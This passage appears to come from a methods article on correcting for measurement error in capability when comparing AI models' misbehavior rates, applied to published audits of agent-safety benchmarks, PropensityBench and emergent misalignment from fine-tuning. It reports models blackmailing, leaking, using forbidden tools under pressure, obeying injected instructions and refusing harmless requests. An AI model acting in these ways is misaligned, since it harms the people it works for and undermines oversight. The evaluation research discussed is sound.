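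The E-value depends heavily on the overall level of misbehavior. Rates of 13% and 5% also differ by 8 points, but their E-value is 4.6, while the E-value for 68% and 60% is 1.5. In the linear model, the leak β(1 − λ)Δ is the same number of points in all three cases. The E-value also doesn't use what the analyst knows about reliability. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that researchers sometimes misuse the E-value, but reply that without it, papers often don't discuss unmeasured confounding. In a survey that they cite, 52 of 69 comparison papers didn't mention it.

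Both measures are suitable when the analyst knows nothing about the confounder. Even a poor measurement of capability provides some information, so the tipping-point reliability is usually more informative.

### Putting a second benchmark on the left

A common but weak test for leftover confounding is to add a second capability benchmark to the regression as another control and see whether the gap in misbehavior changes. Pei, Pischke and Schwandt (2019) show why this kind of test is weak in *Poorly Measured Confounders are More Useful on the Left*, using the example of schooling's effect on wages, where family background may influence both. An economist may have only a crude measure of background, such as whether the household had a library card. Error in that measure shrinks its coefficient toward zero, so adding it to the regression barely changes the estimated effect of schooling, and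 the economist wrongly concludes that background doesn't matter.

They recommend using the crude measure as the outcome instead. Error in an outcome adds noise but does not bias the coefficients. To compare two developers, the analyst regresses the second benchmark W₂ on the group label G and the first benchmark W. If the first benchmark had captured all the capability difference, the coefficient on G would be zero. In the two-developer example, it is 0.55 units, the same capability difference that remained between matched models.

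Multiplying that by the true slope of 10 gives the leak of 5.5 points, so the test also measures how much confounding is left. The true slope has to come from one of the earlier corrections.

The left-hand-side test also detects inflation in the first benchmark. If the more capable developer's scores on it are 0.3 units too high, the coefficient falls to 0.35 units, which corresponds exactly to the smaller false gap of 3.5 points. The analyst doesn't need to know λ or δ separately.

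Pei and colleagues calculated how often each test would detect a real imbalance with 100 observations, when 85% of the crude measure's remaining variance was error. Over the range of imbalances that they examined, comparing coefficients never detected it more than 65% of the time. The left-hand-side test detected the largest imbalances almost every time. In the two-developer example with two equally good benchmarks, large-sample formulas give these detection rates:

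| Number of models | Second benchmark as the outcome | Second benchmark as an added control |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 50% | about 20% |
| 100 | about 90% | about 50% |

With 20 models, even the better test detects the imbalance less than a third of the time. A coefficient near zero in a small panel is therefore weak evidence that the adjustment worked, and the analyst should look at its confidence interval. If the interval reaches 0.8 units, leftover confounding could still contribute up to 8 points to the result.

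Errors in the second benchmark also affect the test. If the two benchmarks' random errors have a covariance of 0.1, the coefficient falls from 0.55 to 0.33 and understates the leftover confounding. If one developer trained on the second benchmark's questions but not the first's, the groups will appear to differ in capability even if they do not. If the second benchmark is near its ceiling, the measured difference between the groups shrinks. Pei and colleagues simulated a similar kind of error, which pulls extreme values toward the middle. The left-hand-side test rejected less often, but it still did better than comparing coefficients in the cases they tried.

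### An outcome that disposition should not affect

A negative-control outcome is one that the suspected confounder affects but the property being compared does not. If models still differ on it after adjustment, the difference must come from confounding that the adjustment missed. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) lists such outcomes among the variables researchers use as proxies for unmeasured confounders.

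For a test of harmful multi-step tasks, the analyst could write a harmless version of each task that requires the same tools and number of steps. For example, the harmless version of booking a flight with a stolen card could be booking one for a customer. Let N be the share of harmless versions that a model completes. Completing them takes ability, and they contain nothing that warrants refusal. The analyst then runs the regression twice, once with misbehavior as the outcome and once with N, controlling for the same benchmark score both times.

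Suppose each unit of capability raises N by 20 points. The benchmark's error shrinks both slopes by the same factor, so the estimated slopes are 6.4 for misbehavior and 12.7 for N. The adjusted gap in N is 20 × 0.36 × 1.5, or 10.9 points, although the true gap at equal capability is zero. The ratio of the misbehavior slope to the N slope is 0.5, and multiplying the gap in N by this ratio attributes about 5.5 points of the 8-point misbehavior gap to leftover capability differences, leaving 2.5 points.

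The algebra is the same as in the left-hand-side test, with N in place of the second benchmark. Its advantage is that N comes from the same setting as the misbehavior rate, so it also reflects trouble with formatting tool requests, which a multiple-choice science exam doesn't measure.

Disposition can still affect N. A cautious developer's models may refuse harmless tasks that look suspicious. If this makes the less capable developer's models refuse 5 percentage points more of the twins, the gap in N grows to 15.9 points, and the analyst subtracts 8 points from the misbehavior gap instead of 5.5. That would remove the remaining 2.5 points, even though they reflect a real difference in disposition. Counting refusals separately from failed attempts helps if the models refuse openly.

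The method also assumes that the harmful task and its harmless twin require the same ability. That is reasonable for booking flights, but it is hard to think of a harmless task that requires the same skills as blackmail, which depends partly on the model noticing that the information gives it leverage.

### Who chooses the range?

One objection to sensitivity analysis is that analysts can choose the assumptions that give the result they want. The corrected gaps in the first table run from −5.4 to 9.9 points. A developer that wants to excuse its models can assume a reliability of 0.5, a rival that wants to condemn them can assume 0.9, and each can present the result as a careful allowance for measurement error. Cinelli and Hazlett argue that no universal threshold for a "robust" result is possible, and they warn that researchers can make a finding look sturdier by comparing the hidden confounder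 with a weak measured one.

The best reply is to use measured reliability to fix the range before anyone looks at the misbehavior rates. This is possible because reliability depends only on benchmark results and group labels. Question-level data give the upper end of the range, and correlations among several benchmarks within groups give the lower end. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* makes a related point about medical studies. It favors assumptions with a direct practical meaning, which experts can judge from what they already know. Its example is the chance that an untreated patient with Chagas disease stops testing positive for antibodies.

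Fixing the range works better for λ than for δ. If the analyst commits to a reliability between 0.6 and 0.8, and tests with paraphrased questions justify limiting inflation to 0.1 units in either direction, the corrected gap lies between 0.6 and 6.4 points. Group 1's models then misbehave more under every assumption in the range. If the analyst can only limit inflation to 0.3 units, the gap lies between −1.5 and 8 points, so its sign is unknown. The evidence on contamination is often too weak to justify the narrower limit, as it was for Baidu's score on GSM8K.

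## Which published comparisons of models survive an allowance for measurement error?

None of the four studies examined here corrects for error in its capability scores, but each publishes enough figures for a rough estimate of what a correction would change. Wang and colleagues, whose audit is the most detailed, tested up to 22 models that nine developers released in 2024 and 2025. For the capability composite, they asked each model the same 500 MMLU questions and the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, once each.

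The study tested whether one agent-safety benchmark can stand in for another. Besides AgentHarm, it used R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels them safe or unsafe, and InjecAgent, which checks whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data its tools return. A fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, covered only five models. The study compared the scores with three outside measures: success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, avoidance of blackmail and leaking, and safety under jailbreak prompts.

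### Harmful tasks and jailbreaks

The largest adjusted correlation was +0.72, between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety. The jailbreak measure uses 50 StrongREJECT requests, each wrapped in three published templates. Wang and colleagues resampled the eight developers in this comparison and got a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97.

Correcting this figure for error in the composite requires the unadjusted correlations. Capability correlates at only +0.08 with jailbreak safety. The audit doesn't report capability's correlation with AgentHarm, but across the 18 models in its main table, AgentHarm safety and provider-reported GPQA score have a rank correlation of +0.11. Working backwards from the adjusted figure and these two correlations gives an unadjusted correlation of about +0.73 between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety. The adjustment barely changed the correlation because measured capability is nearly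 unrelated to both tests.

The composite's reliability is less certain. Wang and colleagues estimated split-half reliabilities of 0.96 for MMLU and 0.97 for GPQA across about 45 models, but those estimates include only error from the choice of questions. Ren and colleagues' benchmarks imply a lower reliability, 0.81, for an average of two benchmarks.

The next table applies the correction for partial correlations at several reliabilities. Its values are approximate recalculations from the published figures, not results from the audit, and they treat rank correlations as ordinary ones. The second column uses the correlations above. The other two use less favorable values, because the +0.11 comes from providers' GPQA scores, not the composite. In an exploratory principal component analysis, AgentHarm fell on the opposite side from MMLU and GPQA, so its correlation with the composite may be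 negative. On a larger panel of 41 models, capability correlated at +0.34 with jailbreak safety.

| Reliability of the composite | Capability correlates +0.11 with AgentHarm, +0.08 with jailbreak safety | −0.30 and +0.08 | +0.30 and +0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as published) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

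Random error in the control could explain the whole correlation only if the control's reliability were about 0.01 in the second column and 0.14 in the last. The composite used as the control correlates at +0.60 with task success, and the square of that correlation, about 0.36, is a lower limit on its reliability. The result therefore survives any plausible amount of random error in the control.

An ability that MMLU and GPQA don't measure could still contribute to the correlation between the two safety tests. To produce the correlation of 0.73 alone, it would have to correlate at about 0.85 with both tests while being almost unrelated to the composite. Skill with tools is the obvious candidate because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, but the jailbreak test doesn't require tools. Wang and colleagues also replaced the AgentHarm score with the models' refusal rate on its tasks, as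 judged by a Gemini model, and the adjusted correlation was still +0.67. If failed attempts had produced most of the original correlation, this change should have lowered it much more.

General over-caution is another possible explanation, because a model that refuses nearly everything looks safe on both tests. Among 17 models, however, the adjusted correlation between AgentHarm safety and refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous was −0.01.

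Missing models are a bigger problem than noise in the control. Command-R and Qwen-2.5-7B produced no usable AgentHarm result. When Wang and colleagues filled in every possible pair of scores for them, the correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. But if both models had a safety score of 0.90, the interval for the correlation would run from −0.22 to 0.90. Such scores are plausible, since Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, scored 0.89. The correlation is well supported only for models that can complete the tool-use test, and it doesn't show that either test measures safety in general.

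### Does noise in the control weaken a partial correlation?

Wang and colleagues warn that error in the capability scores can weaken a partial correlation. This holds for some of their results but not for others, because random error in the control moves a partial correlation toward the unadjusted one, which may be larger or smaller.

The next table shows this for four of their pairs, using the same approximate method. R-Judge specificity is the share of harmless records that a model labels harmless. Balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe. The audit reports R-Judge's correlations with MMLU and GPQA separately, and the calculation combines them into about +0.12 for specificity and +0.65 for balanced accuracy.

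| Pair | Unadjusted (approximate) | Published partial correlation | Corrected, reliability 0.80 | Corrected, reliability 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm and jailbreak safety | +0.73 | +0.72 | +0.72 | +0.72 |
| R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail or leaks | +0.27 | +0.37 | +0.39 | +0.43 |
| AgentHarm and task success | −0.12 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy and task success | +0.51 | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.24 |

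In the second and third rows, adjusting for capability moved the correlation away from zero, so error in the control did weaken the adjusted correlation, as they warned. In the last row, more capable models do better both at judging records and at serving customers. Most of the unadjusted correlation of +0.51 comes from capability, and adjusting for a noisy measure of capability removes only part of that contribution. The adjusted correlation of +0.19 would fall to zero if the measure's reliability were about 0.77, only slightly below the figure implied by Ren and colleagues' benchmarks.

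None of the partial correlations with task success was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues estimate that a panel of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is at least 0.62, so they don't treat these null results as evidence that safety scores and task success are unrelated. Correcting for measurement error makes the results less conclusive, because the point estimates move in different directions and their intervals widen.

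The adjusted correlation between R-Judge scores and blackmail changes sign with the choice of R-Judge metric, so it isn't worth correcting for measurement error. On the 18 models that completed all three main benchmarks, the correlation was +0.41 when the R-Judge score was specificity and −0.46 when it was the share of unsafe records caught.

The scoring of invalid answers can also matter more than reliability. Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid output on only 116 of 300 InjecAgent items. Its robustness was 32% on those items, but it would be 12% if all invalid outputs counted as successful attacks and 74% if they all counted as safe. More capable models tended to give a larger share of valid outputs (a correlation of +0.55 across 21 models). InjecAgent's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was +0.28 when Wang and colleagues left out invalid outputs and +0.40 when they counted them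 as attacks. That difference is twice the change produced by lowering the reliability from 1 to 0.65 in the second row of the table.

### Capability and blackmail

Measurement error can't explain why the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks shrank from −0.44 among 21 models to −0.16 among 40. If reliability is 0.80 in both panels, dividing each correlation by the square root of 0.80 gives −0.49 and −0.18. For measurement error alone to produce the change, reliability in the larger panel would have to be about an eighth of that in the smaller one.

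The newer models didn't follow the old pattern. The correlation was +0.07 among the 19 models that Wang and colleagues added, and random measurement error can't reverse a correlation's sign. They added the models in two batches, with a correlation of +0.54 among the six models in one and +0.01 among the thirteen in the other. Chance could also explain the change in correlation, since the 95% interval for that change runs from −0.25 to +0.78.

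Error in the misbehavior rate also shrinks a correlation, though not a regression slope. The blackmail and leaking scenarios agree only moderately, and their combined score has an estimated reliability of 0.70. Correcting for this error too would give correlations of −0.59 and −0.21. This may overcorrect, because a model could have a real tendency to leak but not to blackmail.

Allowing for measurement error strengthens one finding about capability. On the 20 models with both measures, capability correlated at +0.60 with task success and at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, a difference of 1.00 (interval 0.49 to 1.48). Random error in the composite shrinks both correlations toward zero, so the true difference is probably larger. But Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the customer-service tasks on the newer models, for which the correlation with blackmail and leaking had weakened.

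### Differences between developers

Wang and colleagues also removed the part of each safety ranking that capability predicts and measured how much of the remaining variation lies between developers. They used 33 models from seven developers, with at least three models from each. On a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 means that all the remaining variation lies between developers, the effect size was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for jailbreak safety. When they left out one developer at a time, the effect size ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and from 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreak safety.

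Without the allowance for chance, developers accounted for 51% of the remaining variance in the first measure and 67% in the second. Capability not removed by the adjustment could explain little of that. On the larger panel, the capability composite correlates at +0.34 with jailbreak safety, so it accounts for about 12% of the variance. If the composite's reliability is 0.80, true capability accounts for 14%, and about 3% of the variance remaining after the adjustment is still due to capability. At a reliability of 0.50, that share is 13%. Even if that entire 13% came from differences between developers, such differences would still account for more than half of the remaining variance for reasons other than capability. For blackmail and leaking, the share due to capability is below 3% even at a reliability of 0.50.

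This calculation could be misleading if real differences between developers hid a steep capability slope in the overall correlation. The correlations among each developer's own models give little sign of that. They vary a lot, but their weighted averages are −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for jailbreak safety, close to the overall figures.

Because the slopes are shallow, inflated benchmark scores also have a limited effect on the adjusted comparisons. Jailbreak scores have a standard deviation of 28.5 points, so a correlation of 0.34 with measured capability implies a slope of about 10 points per standard deviation of capability. If contamination raised one developer's capability scores by 0.3 standard deviations, its adjusted jailbreak safety would change by about 3 points. That is small compared with the range of jailbreak scores, from 9% for Mistral-Large to 98% or 99%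 for models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The same reasoning applies to o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the matched pair whose rates of blackmail or leaking were 80 points apart. If the steeper correlation of −0.44 is right and the composite's reliability is 0.80, one standard deviation of capability corresponds to about 14 points of misbehavior. A hidden capability gap would have to be almost six standard deviations to explain the 80-point difference. DeepSeek-V3 would also have to be the more capable model, since more capable models misbehave more under this assumption, but o3-mini has the higher GPQA score.

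So the differences between these developers' models are too large for error in the composite to explain, but their cause is less clear. Wang and colleagues warn that the composite may not measure the ability to act as an agent, that each developer contributes few models, and that models from the same developer aren't independent draws from a population. Their earlier result shows how much a small panel can mislead. R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety correlated at −0.64 among the first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but at +0.02 among 18 models.

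### Is propensity unrelated to capability?

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) designed *PropensityBench* to keep capability out of the misbehavior test. An agent gets a task and two tools, one safe and the other dangerous and explicitly forbidden. The instructions describe both tools as equally able to complete the task. The safe tool always returns an error message that reports a server problem. If the agent doesn't then use the forbidden tool, it receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, for example about deadlines or financial losses. The propensity score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool.

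Twelve models' scores for propensity to misbehave ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.10 between these scores and LMArena ratings, and concluded that capability is "largely decoupled" from propensity. The sign of the correlation is unclear because a figure caption relates the ratings to propensity, while the main text relates them to safety.

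Random error in the ratings can't hide a strong relationship within this panel. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation of 0.10 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.14. For the true correlation to be 0.5, the reliability would have to be as low as 0.04. The propensity scores add almost no error, since they varied by only about a point between three runs.

The main limitation is the small number of models. With twelve, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.50 to +0.64. The data are therefore compatible with a true correlation of −0.4 or +0.5, either of which would matter for an adjustment. This panel has no clear overall trend, but that does not establish that capability and propensity are decoupled.

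The correlation also doesn't account for which developer made each model. OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios, compared with 33.2% for the smaller o3-mini. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 55.4%, compared with 66.5% for the 8B version. Google's models show the reverse order, with 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 68.0% for the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. Greater capability may therefore lower propensity among some developers' models, while the high propensity scores of Google's strong models cancel the trend across the panel. An adjustment uses the slope within developers, which could differ from zero even if the overall correlation is near zero.

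Google's three models average 74.9% and OpenAI's four average 26.4%, a very large gap of about 48 points. At the observed correlation, one standard deviation in LMArena rating corresponds to about 3 points of propensity, or about 5 after correcting for a reliability of 0.5. Even with that correction, Google's and OpenAI's models would have to be about nine standard deviations apart in rating for capability to account for the gap. If the correlation were 0.64, at the edge of the interval, they would still have to be almost three standard deviations apart, before correcting for reliability.

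Systematic error is harder to rule out. Given the selective reporting on LMArena, one developer's ratings may overstate its models' general ability. The propensity score may also partly measure capability, although it was designed not to. The forbidden tool takes no inputs, whereas the safe one requires the agent to collect information with other tools first. A model too weak to do this can use only the forbidden tool. This may partly explain why Qwen 3 8B used the forbidden tool in 57.8% of scenarios before any pressure was applied, although Gemini 2.5 Pro also did so in 37.1%.

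### Before and after fine-tuning

Comparing a model with a modified version of itself avoids many of these problems. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, did this for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow material, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehavior before and after. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20% to 60%, which is 40 of a possible 80 points, counts as 0.5.

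For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same training settings and random seed. This design did not ensure equal capability loss, but the difference was small. On science questions, school mathematics and instruction following, the misaligned models lost 1.36 percentage points on average and the controls gained 0.14.

This comparison matters most for hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination. Graders score these against a reference answer, so a model that has merely forgotten facts could look more misaligned. The average increase was 0.261 for the misaligned models and −0.023 for the controls, a difference of 0.28.

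A capability gap of 1.5 points would explain half of that difference under an extreme estimate of how much misbehavior rises as capability falls. The estimate comes from Ministral-3-14B, which lost 6.7 points of capability while its misbehavior on these four measures rose by about 0.63. If capability loss caused all of that rise, each lost point would add 0.094, and a gap of 1.5 points would add 0.14. The true share is probably much smaller. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points and Gemma-3-12B gained 1.3, yet their overall increases in misbehavior across all eight measures were nearly identical, at 0.217 and 0.220.

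Domingues and colleagues' second argument is less secure. Across the fine-tuned models, the correlations between capability change and the four kinds of misbehavior ranged from −0.04 to −0.27, and they infer that capability loss explains little of the variation in misbehavior. But each capability change is the difference between two noisy scores, and when most changes are small, as here, much of their variation can be error. If the reliability of the changes were only 0.25, the strongest correlation would be −0.54 after correction, and capability loss would account for 29% of the variation in hallucination instead of 7%. The comparison with matched controls doesn't depend on this reliability, because random errors in the capability changes average out.

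Some of the measured capability loss may be misbehavior. Models trained on incorrect legal advice scored 10.6 points lower on science questions and 5.6 points lower on mathematics, but only 0.3 points lower on following instructions. They may have learned a habit of giving wrong answers, which would worsen their results on both capability and hallucination tests. Controlling for the capability score would then remove part of the effect under study. Domingues and colleagues leave out a capability test if its subject overlaps with the training data, but a habit learned from legal advice could still lower the science score.

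The choice of capability test can also reverse the apparent change in capability. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, accuracy on the fine-tuning task rose for nearly all models, but some began giving meaningless replies, which the safety classifier often marked as unsafe. If an analyst used task accuracy as the measure of capability, these models would seem to have become more capable and less safe. Controlling for task accuracy would miss the loss of coherence that had changed their safety scores.

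Domingues and colleagues score coherence separately and exclude incoherent answers from the misbehavior rates, which prevents that mistake but creates a selection problem. Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points on average, so its rates after fine-tuning come from a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of answers. Gemma-4-31B's share fell by only 0.9 points, so the difference between the two models' misbehavior rates may partly reflect which prompts each model answered coherently.
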